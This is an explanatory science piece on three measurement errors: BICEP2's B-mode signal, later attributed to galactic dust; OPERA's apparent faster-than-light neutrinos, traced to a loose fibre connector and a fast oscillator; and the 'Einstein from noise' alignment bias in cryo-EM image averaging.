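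In *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014) reported far more B-mode power between ℓ = 30 and ℓ = 150 than lensing could explain. The best fit was *r* = 0.20 (+0.07, −0.05). The excess over lensing and noise had a significance of 5.2 sigma. When the team assumed that any excess had the shape expected from gravitational waves, they could reject *r* = 0 at 7.0 sigma.

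Neither figure accounted for dust. The 7.0 sigma comes from comparing a sky with gravitational waves to one with neither gravitational waves nor dust. It practically rules out a chance fluctuation, but it doesn't measure the probability that the excess came from dust.

### What the null tests excluded

The team devoted much of its effort to showing that the telescope had not created the signal. It split its data in half in 14 different ways. For each split, it made a map from each half, subtracted one map from the other and halved the result. Suppose one half contains the sky pattern S and a fault F, while the other contains only S. Their average is S + F/2, and half their difference is F/2. The subtraction removes the sky and leaves the fault as strong as it was in the combined map, so anything but noise in a difference map would have revealed a problem.

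| Data compared | Error the comparison could reveal |
|---|---|
| First and second halves of the observations | Slow changes in the equipment |
| Sweeps to the left and to the right | Wrongly corrected delays in the detectors |
| Different compass directions | Radiation from objects on the ground |
| Moon above and below the horizon | Stray light from the Moon |
| Telescope turned to different angles | Detectors that point in slightly different directions |
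| Different groups of detectors or readout channels | A fault in one part of the camera |

These tests produced 112 probabilities involving B-modes. One was below 0.01 and one was above 0.99, about as many as chance would produce. Several E-mode tests failed, which the team attributed to tiny differences in calibration between the halves. The E-modes were hundreds of times stronger than the noise, so even a tiny mismatch left a detectable remainder. The B-mode signal was at most about ten times the noise, so the same mismatch would have been undetectable.

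A fault that affects both halves equally cancels too, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Ade and colleagues therefore looked for such faults separately. They measured polarisation by comparing two detectors in a pair, so if the two viewed slightly different areas, a difference in temperature could pass for polarisation. They mapped each detector's field of view, simulated the false B-modes that would result and filtered out the largest effects. The remaining correction was *r* = 0.001. Maps from BICEP1, an earlier telescope with a different kind of detector, also showed part of the same pattern, at about three sigma.

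All this made a convincing case that the pattern was in the sky, but it did not rule out dust, which glows in the sky too. If S consists of a background C and dust D, the difference between two halves is (C + D) − (C + D) = 0, whatever the proportions of C and D. The 14 tests would therefore have come out the same if the whole excess had been dust. For the same reason, more data of the same kind could not separate dust from background. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (Ade, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015) confirmed the excess with the Keck Array, a group of similar telescopes at the South Pole, but those telescopes had observed the same patch at the same frequency and so recorded the same dust.

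### Separating dust from background

The dust grains between the stars are about 0.1 micrometres across and have a temperature of around 20 K. They are not round, and they tend to line up with the galaxy's magnetic field. Each grain emits more strongly along its longer axis, so the combined glow of many aligned grains is polarised. The polarisation pattern depends on how the magnetic field bends and how the dust is distributed, and it can contain B-modes.

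Astronomers can tell the two sources apart by their colour. They express the brightness of a map as a temperature, on a scale that gives the CMB the same value at every frequency. On this scale dust is about 24.5 times as bright at 353 GHz, one of Planck's frequencies, as at 150 GHz. If C is the background at some point and D is the dust at 150 GHz, then the two maps show

M₁₅₀ = C + D
M₃₅₃ = C + 24.5D

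and therefore D = (M₃₅₃ − M₁₅₀)/23.5. If both maps show 0.1 µK, there is no dust at that point. If the second shows 2.45 µK, it is all dust. BICEP2 supplied only the first equation, which has two unknowns.

The team did use a second frequency to check for another foreground, synchrotron radiation, which fast electrons emit as they spiral through the magnetic field. It is brightest at low frequencies, and WMAP, an earlier American satellite, had provided public maps of polarised light at 23 GHz. The team extrapolated from these maps and found that synchrotron radiation could account for only *r* = 0.0008 ± 0.0041. Planck had measured polarised dust, but its only data release by then covered temperature alone, according to *Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)* (2026).

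### Estimating dust without a map

The BICEP2 team had no map of polarised dust, so it used models. The published paper describes five. One took an older dust map and assumed that 5% of the dust's light was polarised everywhere. Two were based on theories of the galaxy's magnetic field. Another came from software for simulating Planck's view of the sky. The team built the last one itself by combining Planck's map of total dust emission with a polarised fraction of 5%. All five predicted much less power than BICEP2 had measured, and the predictions would have had to be five to ten times as large to explain the whole excess.

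The agreement between the models was less reassuring than it seemed, because in all of them the average polarised fraction in the BICEP2 patch was between 5.0% and 5.7%. Power is proportional to the square of brightness, so it is also proportional to the square of this fraction, *p*. For the team's own model, subtracting dust left *r* at roughly 0.20 − 13*p*². That gives *r* = 0.17 if the fraction is 5%, and zero if it is about 13%. The team noted that 13% was well above the usual assumption, but that no public data ruled it out.

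The team also compared the predicted dust patterns with its own map and found no significant match. This was weak evidence against dust, because the models' polarisation directions were largely guesses, and a model with the right amount of dust but the wrong directions would not have matched the map.

The March preprint had contained a sixth model, based on information from Planck conference talks. *Cosmic backgrounds of relic gravitons and their absolute normalization* (2014) objects that neither side should rest its case on "digitizing powerpoint presentations that were not intended to be used this way". A slide image also lacks the error estimates needed to use the data. Planck's first papers on polarised dust covered only regions where the systematic uncertainties were small and dust dominated the emission, which left out 21% of the sky, including the BICEP2 patch. The BICEP2 team dropped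 the sixth model from the published version.

The team had one direct piece of evidence about the signal's colour. BICEP1 had also observed at 100 GHz, where dust should be fainter still, and had detected part of the pattern there. This counted against dust at 1.7 sigma. To see how often dust could mislead them, the researchers simulated 500 skies in which dust caused the entire excess. In 45 of them, or about one in eleven, the result was even less favourable to dust than the real one, so the BICEP1 data were only weak evidence that the signal came from the early universe.

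Gravitational waves as strong as BICEP2 reported (*r* = 0.2) would add about 10% to the temperature variations at the largest angular sizes, but Planck's temperature data had already given a limit of *r* < 0.11. The BICEP2 team acknowledged this conflict. It mentioned extra dust as one possible explanation, but showed how a change to the standard account of the early density fluctuations might reconcile the two results.

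Two groups soon re-examined the dust using what Planck had made public, and both inferred that contamination could be high. Flauger, Hill and Spergel (2014), in *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region*, pointed out that the patch contains little dust, but the dust's light appears to be more polarised than average. A region with half the dust and twice the polarised fraction produces the same B-modes. Mortonson and Seljak (2014), in *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes*, also allowed for uncertainty about polarised dust.

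Flauger and colleagues also found a weakness in the BICEP2 team's test at 100 GHz. The team had measured the colour of the whole B-mode signal, including the part due to lensing. That part is CMB light and has the CMB's colour, so including it made the remaining excess look less like dust. When the team repeated the analysis for the excess alone, the evidence against dust became somewhat weaker. The team rejected two further objections from Flauger and colleagues, about chance variation between patches of sky and noise in the dust models.

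By the time the paper came out in June, Planck's new results had shown that the polarised fraction of the dust's emission reached 20% in places and tended to be higher where there was less dust. In a note added to the paper, the team conceded that the contamination might well be greater than any of its models had predicted.

### Planck's dust measurement

In September 2014, the Planck team published *Planck intermediate results. XXX. The angular power spectrum of polarized dust emission* (Adam, Ade and colleagues, 2014). The team measured polarised dust in and around the BICEP2 patch at 353 GHz, where dust far outshines the CMB's B-modes, and calculated how bright the dust would be at 150 GHz.

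The calculation relies on the dust's spectrum. The dust's brightness at frequency ν is proportional to ν^1.59 times the radiation of an ideal black body at 19.6 K, so its brightness at 150 GHz is 6.1% of its brightness at 353 GHz. Converting to the temperature scale of the CMB lowers this to 4.5%. The Planck and BICEP2 detectors each accept a range of frequencies, and accounting for those ranges lowers it to 4.08%, the inverse of the 24.5 used above.

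Power is the square of brightness, so the factor for power is 0.0408² = 0.00166, or about 1/600. Adam and colleagues first made a rough estimate from the total brightness of dust in the area. Regions that bright typically have a B-mode power of 13.4 µK² at 353 GHz, which scales to

13.4 × 0.00166 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻² µK²

at 150 GHz. That was more than the entire BICEP2 excess, but individual regions vary widely around the typical value. They then measured the power directly, and after scaling obtained 1.32 × 10⁻² µK² for multipoles between 40 and 120. Working backwards, this corresponds to about 7.9 µK² at 353 GHz.

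Gravitational waves with *r* = 0.2 would give 1.34 × 10⁻² µK², so dust alone could produce nearly the whole signal. The close match was partly luck, since the dust estimate had a statistical error of 0.29 × 10⁻² µK² and a similar error from the scaling. With both errors included, dust could imitate any *r* from about 0.14 to 0.26, within one sigma. The estimate also covered 689 square degrees, a larger area than BICEP2's own patch. The measurement did not show how much of the signal was dust.

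Adam and colleagues undermined the reasoning behind the choice of the BICEP2 patch. They examined 352 overlapping areas far from the plane of the galaxy and found none in which researchers could look for the primordial signal without subtracting dust. Some areas had about half as much contamination as the BICEP2 patch, but maps of total dust emission could not reliably identify them. *An Introduction to the Planck Mission* (2017) similarly describes the mistaken assumption that polarised light from dust must be faintest where the dust is faintest.

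### The joint analysis

To find out how much of the signal was dust, the two teams had to combine their maps. Planck's polarisation maps were around 20 times noisier than the best available map of the patch, made from BICEP2 and Keck Array data. In *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data*, Ade, Aghanim and colleagues (2015) worked around this noise by correlating the maps, which meant multiplying the BICEP2/Keck pattern at 150 GHz by the Planck pattern at 353 GHz and averaging the result. The noise in the two maps is unrelated, so it tends to average out, while a pattern that appears in both remains.

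If C is now the power of the background, D is the power of the dust at 353 GHz, and α ≈ 0.04 is the ratio of the dust's brightness at the two frequencies, then on average

150 × 150 = C + α²D
150 × 353 = C + αD

The products of background and dust average to zero because the two patterns are unrelated. Subtracting α times the second line from the first leaves (1 − α)C, which contains no dust. The teams used this subtraction as a check. For their main result, they fitted *r* and the amount of dust together, using Planck's maps at 217 and 353 GHz.

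The correlation between the 150 and 353 GHz maps was highly significant and much stronger than the CMB could produce. The teams detected dust at 5.1 sigma. The best fit was *r* = 0.048, with an uncertainty of +0.035 and −0.032, and the upper limit was *r* < 0.12 at 95% confidence. Of the simulations with dust but no gravitational waves, 8% gave at least as strong a hint of a positive *r*, so the teams reported no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves.

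The fit put the dust power at 3.3 µK² at 353 GHz. At 150 GHz that is about 0.0055 µK², as much as gravitational waves with *r* near 0.08 would produce. This is roughly 40% of Planck's September estimate, and the larger area used in September may account for some of the difference. The dust's equivalent *r* and the best-fit *r* add up to less than the original 0.20. Part of that gap may be chance, since the Keck data favoured a lower *r* than BICEP2's. A shift that large occurred in about 10% of the simulations.

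The small positive value of *r* also depended on the assumed spectrum of the dust, because Planck's data on the patch were too noisy to determine it. The teams took the exponent of 1.59 from other parts of the sky. With an exponent of 1.3, the best value of *r* fell to 0.021, and with 1.9 it rose to 0.073. The teams also assumed that the dust has the same pattern at both frequencies. If the patterns differed enough to weaken their correlation by 10%, some of the dust signal would be counted as gravitational waves, raising *r* by about 0.018.

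This time the teams ran null tests for dust, applying their method to simulated skies that contained dust but no gravitational waves, including 139 with dust patterns from a model of the real sky. As they expected, the best value of *r* came out above zero in about half of them, and on average dust did not bias the result. One of the 139 produced a false detection at 3.3 sigma, apparently through an unlikely combination of noise and background.

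### Limits since 2015

The same group has continued observing from the South Pole, now at several frequencies. According to *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025), the limit on *r* fell to 0.09 with data up to 2014, 0.062 with data up to 2015 and 0.036 with data up to 2018. For the last of these limits, published in 2021, the group combined its own maps at 95, 150 and 220 GHz with Planck and WMAP maps from 23 to 353 GHz, and fitted seven foreground properties along with *r*. The best-fit value was *r* = 0.014, with an uncertainty of about 0.01, which is compatible with zero.

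Other researchers have since obtained slightly lower limits, mostly from the same B-mode data. *Inflation at the End of 2025* (2025) gives *r* < 0.034 and attributes the difference to numerical precision and an assumption about the gravitational-wave spectrum. *First constraints on causal sources of primordial gravitational waves* (2026) adds B-mode measurements from another South Pole telescope, allows for a second kind of gravitational-wave source, and gives *r* < 0.033. The official limit has not changed since 2021, and *A Global Overview of Starobinsky Inflation beyond slow-roll with CMB-BAO data* (September 2026) still cites 0.036 as the current value.

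BICEP2 therefore measured real B-modes, but the evidence did not support the origin that its team proposed for them. *An Introduction to the Planck Mission* states that the signal was due to dust and not to any effect in the CMB. The joint analysis does not support such a strong conclusion. It detected lensing, which is an effect in the CMB, at 7.0 sigma, and it did not rule out some gravitational waves. With *r* below 0.036, gravitational waves could supply at most about 18% of the power that the team had attributed to them. Some of the leading theories fit within that limit. One of the oldest, which Alexei Starobinsky proposed in 1980, predicts an *r* of roughly 0.004, so its B-modes would have about a fiftieth of the power announced in 2014.

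## How did a fibre-optic connection make neutrinos seem faster than light?

In September 2011, physicists in the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had reached their detector in Italy about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. According to special relativity, nothing with mass can travel that fast. The result came from faulty equipment. The measurement required clocks 730 km apart to agree within a few nanoseconds, but a badly fitted fibre-optic connector at the Italian end had delayed the time signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A second fault partly offset this error.

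### The timing chain

Neutrinos have no electric charge and very little mass, and they interact with matter so rarely that a beam of them can pass through the Earth's crust. OPERA's main purpose was to detect neutrinos that had changed type on the way from CERN, but its members realised they could also measure the particles' speed. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes their method.

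An accelerator at CERN fired protons at a graphite target in pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds. The collisions produced short-lived particles called mesons, which decayed into neutrinos as they travelled down a one-kilometre tunnel. The team could not observe when each neutrino was produced, so it timed the protons, using a sensor around the beam pipe that recorded the strength of each pulse as it passed. The mesons travelled at nearly the speed of light, so not knowing where each one decayed added an error of less than 0.2 ns.

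At the other end, in the Gran Sasso laboratory under a mountain in central Italy, a few of the neutrinos struck atoms in or near the detector. The charged particles from these collisions made plastic strips flash, and the electronics recorded the time of each flash. Surveyors had measured the distance from the proton sensor to the detector as 731,278.0 metres, give or take 20 centimetres. Light would cover that distance in 2,439,281 ns.

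Both ends got the time from GPS satellites. Ordinary GPS receivers are accurate only to about 100 ns, so in 2008 CERN and OPERA installed a matching pair of better ones, each with a caesium atomic clock. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the pair, and its German counterpart checked the time link between the two sites with portable equipment.

GPS signals cannot penetrate a mountain, so the Italian receiver stood above ground. Every millisecond, the surface station sent a pulse of light down 8.3 km of optical fibre to OPERA's master clock. An oscillator kept time between pulses, and the clock sent the time to circuit boards on the detector. These boards counted in steps of 10 ns and reset to zero every 0.6 seconds. The team had to know the delay at every link to correct for it.

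| Link | Delay or offset (ns) | Uncertainty (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| Proton sensor to recorder at CERN | 580 | 5.0 |
| Difference between the two GPS receivers | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Fibre from the surface to the master clock | 40,996 | 1.0 |
| Master clock to the detector's circuit boards | 4,263 | 1.0 |
| Flash in the plastic to timestamp | 59.6 | 3.8 |

### The September result

Each pulse of protons lasted about 170 times as long as the reported effect, and any proton in it could have produced a given neutrino. The team therefore added up the recorded shapes of the pulses, compared the total with the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos, and worked out how far in time it had to shift one pattern to match the other. The neutrinos appeared to arrive 60.7 ns early, with a statistical error of 6.9 ns and a systematic error of 7.4 ns.

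If light takes a time *T* and the neutrinos arrive earlier by δt, their fractional excess over the speed of light is

(v − c)/c = δt/(T − δt) ≈ 60.7/2,440,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

or about 7.5 km per second. Light would have been about 18 metres behind at the finish. The two errors combine to √(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 ns, so the result stood 6.0 sigma from zero.

The result was above the usual five-sigma threshold for a discovery, though below the eight sigma that Lyons later suggested for this claim. A systematic error of 10 ns instead of 7.4 ns would have been enough to bring the result down to five sigma.

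The team used blind analysis, which prevents researchers from adjusting their methods until the result looks right. It ran the whole comparison with deliberately outdated calibrations from 2006, which gave a meaningless early arrival of 1,048.5 ns. It applied the corrections, which came to −987.8 ns, only after it had finished measuring the distance and the delays. However, blind analysis cannot reveal that one of the calibrations is wrong. The team also compared daytime results with night-time ones, and summer results with those from spring and autumn, and found no significant difference. A constant delay cancels in such comparisons, just as dust did in BICEP2's difference maps.

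### An objection from theory

Within about a week, Cohen and Glashow (2011), two physicists at Boston University, argued in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities* that the neutrinos could not have travelled so fast. A charged particle that moves through water faster than light does in water gives off a glow called Cherenkov radiation and loses energy. Neutrinos have no charge, but the weak nuclear force acts on them. Cohen and Glashow showed that a neutrino moving faster than light does in a vacuum should lose energy in a similar way, by creating pairs of electrons and positrons (the electron's antiparticle) through this force.

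They expressed the excess speed as δ = (v² − c²)/c², which is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for OPERA's neutrinos. Pairs can form when a neutrino's energy exceeds 2*m*/√δ, where *m* is the electron's mass in energy units. That comes to about 140 million electronvolts, and the neutrinos in the CERN beam had on average more than a hundred times as much. Each pair would carry off about three-quarters of the neutrino's energy. The rate of energy loss grows with the sixth power of the energy, so the fastest losses occur at the top of the range. If a neutrino starts with energy E₀, then after 730 km its energy E is given by

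1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/12.5⁵

with all energies in GeV (billions of electronvolts). A neutrino that starts with 40 GeV arrives with 12.5, and one that starts with 17 GeV arrives with 12.0. Hardly any should arrive with more than 12.5 GeV. But OPERA had recorded plenty of them. When its members split their best-measured neutrinos into two groups by energy, the upper group averaged 42.9 GeV.

ICARUS, a detector filled with liquid argon in the same underground laboratory, received the same beam. In *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos* (2011), Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, including Cohen, tested the prediction. They corrected a numerical factor in the original formula, which moved the limit to about 13 GeV. They also replaced the smooth energy loss with a simulation of separate emissions, because a neutrino of typical energy would travel about 490 km before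 its first emission, and some would arrive without emitting anything. Even so, neutrinos as fast as OPERA's should have left 7.4 million electron–positron pairs in the detector. The team found none, but it recorded 25 collisions that deposited more than 25 GeV. A beam that had lost no energy should have produced about 18 such collisions, and a faster-than-light beam practically none.

In 1987, detectors had picked up neutrinos from a supernova about 168,000 light-years away, close to the time when its light arrived. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Those neutrinos had roughly a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so it was still possible that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light. OPERA's data showed no sign that the effect grew with energy, but the uncertainties were too large to rule that out.

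Cohen and Glashow's argument assumes that energy and momentum are conserved in the usual way and that the neutrinos' excess speed changes little with energy in the relevant range. Brodsky and Gardner (2011), in *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited*, described a kind of model that escapes the argument. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) found that the argument applied to nearly all the models proposed by then, but stressed that a theoretical argument can rule out a model but never an experiment. That seems right. The argument did make the faster-than-light interpretation much less plausible, because anyone who accepted that interpretation would have had to give up other well-tested physics, but it did not indicate which part of the timing chain the team should check.

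### Short pulses

Many physicists suspected that the error came from how the long proton and neutrino pulses were matched. If the recorded shape of the proton pulses differed slightly from that of the neutrino pulses, for instance because the target heated up during each 10.5-microsecond pulse, the best match might be off by tens of nanoseconds.

CERN therefore provided a special beam between 22 October and 6 November 2011. Its bunches were about 3 ns long and 524 ns apart, so the team could assign each neutrino to a bunch without statistical matching. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual and produced only 20 usable neutrinos. But the individual times scattered by only 16.4 ns, so the error on their average was 16.4/√20, or about 3.7 ns, and the neutrinos were measured as arriving 62.1 ns early.

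Adam and colleagues added this test to a revised version of their paper in November. Their reanalysis of the long pulses gave 57.8 ns, at 6.2 sigma. The new run removed the suspected error and most concerns about slow changes in the target and the beam. But it used the same fibre, master clock and circuit boards. The clock was 73 ns late for both short and long pulses, so the two runs had the same error and agreed.

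### How a loose connector delays a signal

Giacomelli (2013) gives an account from inside the collaboration in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity*. Outside physicists suggested several checks, including measuring all the cables again, but the team could not remeasure the long fibre until data-taking ended for the year. When it did, between 6 and 8 December 2011, it found that the fibre was not properly connected to OPERA's master clock and that the time signal arrived about 73 ns late.

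The light itself was not slow. In 73 ns light travels about 22 metres through empty space, far more than any gap in a connector. The delay arose in the receiver, which converts light into an electrical signal. A connector that does not sit properly lets less light through. In a simple model of the receiver, the light produces a current *I*, which charges a capacitance *C* until the voltage reaches a threshold *V*. Only then does the electronics register a pulse. This takes a time

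t = CV/I

so half the light takes twice as long. If a receiver needs 73 ns at full brightness, it needs 146 ns at half brightness, and the pulse registers 73 ns late. (These numbers are only an illustration.) Physicists call this effect time walk. In a later paper, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, blame it on the low intensity of the light at the end of the fibre. One pulse still arrived every millisecond and the clock kept running, so nothing had obviously broken.

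The late signal made the neutrinos look early, just as starting a stopwatch late makes a runner look fast. Suppose the surface station sends a pulse at exactly noon, and a neutrino arrives *n* nanoseconds after the master clock registers that pulse. The team thought the pulse took 40,996 ns to reach the master clock, so it calculated the neutrino's arrival time as noon + 40,996 + *n*. The pulse actually took 41,069 ns, so the neutrino arrived at noon + 41,069 + *n*, 73 ns later than the team calculated.

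The actual error was 73 times the published uncertainty for the fibre delay, which was 1.0 ns. The team had measured the delay by sending signals down the fibre and back along a second one, and by carrying an atomic clock between the two ends, and the results agreed. But these measurements dated from 2006 and 2007, as Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) point out in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*. The neutrino data came from 2009 to 2011. The 1.0 ns covered only the precision of the original measurements, not any later change in the delay.

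### The oscillator

Correcting for the connector did not solve the problem. Subtracting 73 ns from 57.8 ns leaves about −15 ns, which would make the neutrinos slower than light. Particles with mass do travel more slowly than light, but at 17 GeV a lag of 15 ns would require a mass of about 60 million electronvolts, and neutrinos have masses below about one electronvolt.

According to Giacomelli, the Bologna group, which had made the measurement, discussed this result at a meeting one Friday afternoon. They checked the calculation and got the same answer. A young colleague then said, "let us hope that there is not a second error", and a "strange and chaotic discussion" began.

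A few days later, a group from Strasbourg found a second fault by sending test signals from the detector into the recording system. The recorded time depended on when in the 0.6-second cycle a signal arrived, because the master clock's oscillator was running fast, gaining about 124 ns every second. The circuit boards restarted their count at the beginning of each cycle, so the error grew from zero to about 74 ns and then dropped back to zero. A fast clock gives timestamps that are too late, so this fault made the neutrinos look slower, the opposite of the connector's effect.

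After the team corrected for every error it knew about, the neutrinos in the long-pulse data were early by 6.5 ns, with a statistical error of 7.4 ns and a systematic error of about 8 ns, which is compatible with the speed of light. The corrections reduced the original 57.8 ns by about 51 ns in total. Correcting for the connector removed 73 ns, so the oscillator and any smaller corrections must have added about 22 ns. In the short-pulse run, the average arrival changed from 62.1 ns early to 1.9 ± 3.7 ns late.

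The first correction produced another impossible speed, so the team had reason to look for a second fault. They would have had less reason if the corrected speed had happened to match the speed of light.

### Dating the fault with cosmic rays

The cable measurement in December showed that the connector was loose then, but not whether it had been loose when OPERA recorded its neutrinos. To find out, the team needed a record of how OPERA's clock had behaved over several years, and another detector in the same laboratory had one.

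LVD, a large detector built to observe neutrinos from exploding stars, stood about 160 metres from OPERA. Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce muons, which are similar to electrons but heavier, and a few can pass through a great deal of rock. The mountain is unusually thin in the direction of the city of Teramo, so about once every four days a muon came in almost horizontally and crossed OPERA, then LVD. The two groups originally compared their records to study large showers of cosmic rays.

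Agafonova and colleagues found 306 such muons in about 1,200 days of data and compared the times the two detectors assigned to each. The time difference should have stayed the same from year to year.

| Period | Muons | LVD time minus OPERA time (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 |
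| June–November 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

From September 2008 until the end of 2011 the difference was larger, which means that OPERA's timestamps were too early. The difference averaged 668 ± 4 ns in that period and 595 ± 8 ns in the normal periods. The shift of 73 ± 9 ns agrees with the direct measurement of the cable. It was present in all the years when OPERA collected its neutrino data, including during the short-pulse run.

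Agafonova and colleagues count May to August 2008 as normal, but the value for that period, 628 ns, lies between the two levels. The connector may have worked loose during those months, or in stages. The shift is large with or without this period, but leaving it out raises the shift to about 90 ns, so the very close agreement with the cable measurement depends partly on how they grouped the data.

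This comparison is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on CERN, the neutrino beam or the 730 km between the laboratories. LVD, like OPERA, received its time from the surface, but through its own fibres. The muon data also confirmed the second fault. OPERA's times for the muons drifted by 114 ± 14 ns per second within the 0.6-second cycle, in line with the 124 ns per second found in direct tests of the oscillator.

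### Independent measurements

ICARUS had also recorded neutrinos from the short pulses of autumn 2011. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (March 2012), Antonello, Aprili and colleagues reported seven of them. They arrived on average 0.3 ns earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 4.9 ns and a systematic error of 9.0 ns, so their speed was consistent with the speed of light.

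ICARUS's seven neutrinos were strong evidence because the two experiments shared much of their timing equipment. ICARUS used the same pulses, the same timing system at CERN and the same GPS equipment above ground in Italy, so a fault in any of these would have made its neutrinos look early too. It had its own detector and its own timing connection from the surface, whose delay its members measured in December 2011. The disagreement therefore pointed to OPERA's equipment underground, but OPERA's members had already found the loose connector by the time the ICARUS result came out.

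In May 2012, CERN provided two more weeks of short pulses, and all four neutrino experiments at Gran Sasso took part. For this run CERN installed White Rabbit, a system that continuously monitors the delay along an optical fibre. Adam and colleagues used it to track the two things that had gone wrong, the fibre delay and the oscillator frequency. They also fitted a faster light converter and measured arrival times with a second set of detectors. Their neutrinos arrived 0.6 ns early, with a statistical error of 0.4 ns and a systematic error of 3.0 ns.

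Antonello, Baiboussinov and colleagues (2012), in *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, synchronised their clocks in several separate ways and timed 25 neutrinos. They found a difference of 0.10 ± 0.67 ± 2.39 ns between the travel times of light and neutrinos. Giacomelli adds that the other experiments got similar results. Any difference between the speeds of neutrinos and light must be at least ten times smaller than OPERA reported.

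### Whether to publish

Some members of the collaboration thought it was premature to announce the result and did not sign the September paper. The others presented the result at a CERN seminar and asked other physicists to examine it. In the paper, Adam and colleagues wrote that no systematic error they knew of could explain the effect, promised to keep looking for unknown ones, and declined to offer a theoretical interpretation.

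Publishing the unexplained 6-sigma result brought the team help that it would not have had if it had kept the result to itself. The team described its timing chain link by link, with an uncertainty for each, so that outsiders could look for weak points. Outsiders suggested measuring the cables again, and the fault turned up within three months. CERN ran the beam in a special mode twice, and other experiments made measurements that they might not otherwise have attempted.

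The critics also have a good case. Before announcing such a result, the team should at least have repeated every calibration it depended on, but it had not measured the fibre's delay since 2007. Giacomelli explained that this had to wait until the end of data-taking, but that is a reason to have delayed the announcement until December. The muon records were also available. By the end of 2010 they contained 55 muons from before September 2008 and 135 from after it, enough to reveal a shift of about 70 ns, but nobody had thought to use them that way. The collaboration also found the loose connector in early December but did not make the problem public until February 2012.

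The request for help seems easier to defend than its timing. The September paper did not claim that relativity was wrong, but the press was bound to report it that way, and waiting a few months would have done little harm.

In March 2012, after a vote of no confidence failed, the collaboration's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned. Both stayed in the collaboration, and their names are on the paper that reported the corrected measurement from May.

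## How can image analysis find a pattern in pure noise?

A program that lines up noisy images with a reference picture and then averages them can reproduce the reference, even if the images contain only noise. Structural biologists call this effect "Einstein from noise", after a demonstration with a portrait of Albert Einstein. In 2013 it was central to a dispute about a published structure of an HIV protein. The analysis introduces the pattern, so it can appear even when nothing is wrong with the specimen or the microscope.

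### Averaging faint images

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) reveals the shapes of proteins. Researchers freeze a thin film of water containing many copies of a protein, fast enough that no ice crystals form, and photograph it with an electron beam. Electrons damage proteins, so researchers have to use a low dose, which makes the pictures very faint. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) put the signal-to-noise ratio below 0.1 in *Quantification of model bias underlying the phenomenon of “Einstein from noise”*.

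Averaging can make up for this, because the average of *N* images of the same thing in the same position has √*N* times less noise than a single image. But the proteins lie in the ice at unknown positions and angles. A program first has to find them, usually by searching the pictures for patches that resemble a template. It then tries many shifts and rotations to match each patch to a reference, and keeps the best match. It averages the patches that show the protein from the same side, and combines the different views into a three-dimensional map.

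This works if the protein is clear enough to determine the best-matching shift and rotation, but when it is too faint, the noise determines them instead.

### Einstein from noise

Wang and colleagues describe how Nikolaus Grigorieff's group generated 1,000 images of pure noise and shifted and rotated each one to match a portrait of Einstein as closely as possible. The average of these images showed a blurred Einstein. Without the alignment, the average would have been close to uniform grey.

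An image with only two pixels is enough to show why. Suppose the reference is bright on the left and dark on the right, or (1, −1). Each noise image consists of two independent random numbers (*a*, *b*) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The only possible shift swaps the two pixels. The match with the reference is *a* − *b* before the swap and *b* − *a* after it, so the program swaps the pixels whenever *b* is larger. The larger number therefore always ends up on the left. On average, the larger of two such numbers is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, and the smaller is −0.56σ. The average of many aligned images therefore approaches

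0.56σ × (1, −1)

which is a faint but exact copy of the reference. If the reference had been (−1, 1), the same noise would have produced the opposite picture.

Collecting more images makes the false result look more certain, as with any systematic error. The random error in each pixel of the average is about 0.83σ/√*N*, so the copy is about 6.8 times this error with 100 images and 68 times with 10,000.

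The same reasoning works for larger images. Let *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*_d be the matches between one noise image and the reference at each of *d* possible shifts. Each of them is zero on average, but the program keeps only the largest, so the match between the final average and the reference is

the average over all images of max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*_d).

The largest of several numbers that vary around zero is positive on average, so this match does not shrink to zero as the number of images grows. The match also increases when the program tries more shifts, because it has more chances to find a good fit.

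In *Einstein from Noise*, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024) worked out how closely the average matches the portrait. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its crests). The phases largely determine where edges and contours appear. If the noise in every pixel is independent and follows a normal distribution, the phases of the average converge to those of the portrait, and their squared error falls in proportion to 1/*N*. The strengths need not converge, so the average resembles the portrait but may not match it exactly. In very large images whose strength is spread over many waves, the average approaches the portrait multiplied by about σ√(2 ln *d*). Other kinds of noise can prevent the phases from converging, but Balanov and colleagues proved that the average remains positively correlated with the reference for practically any noise that averages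 to zero.

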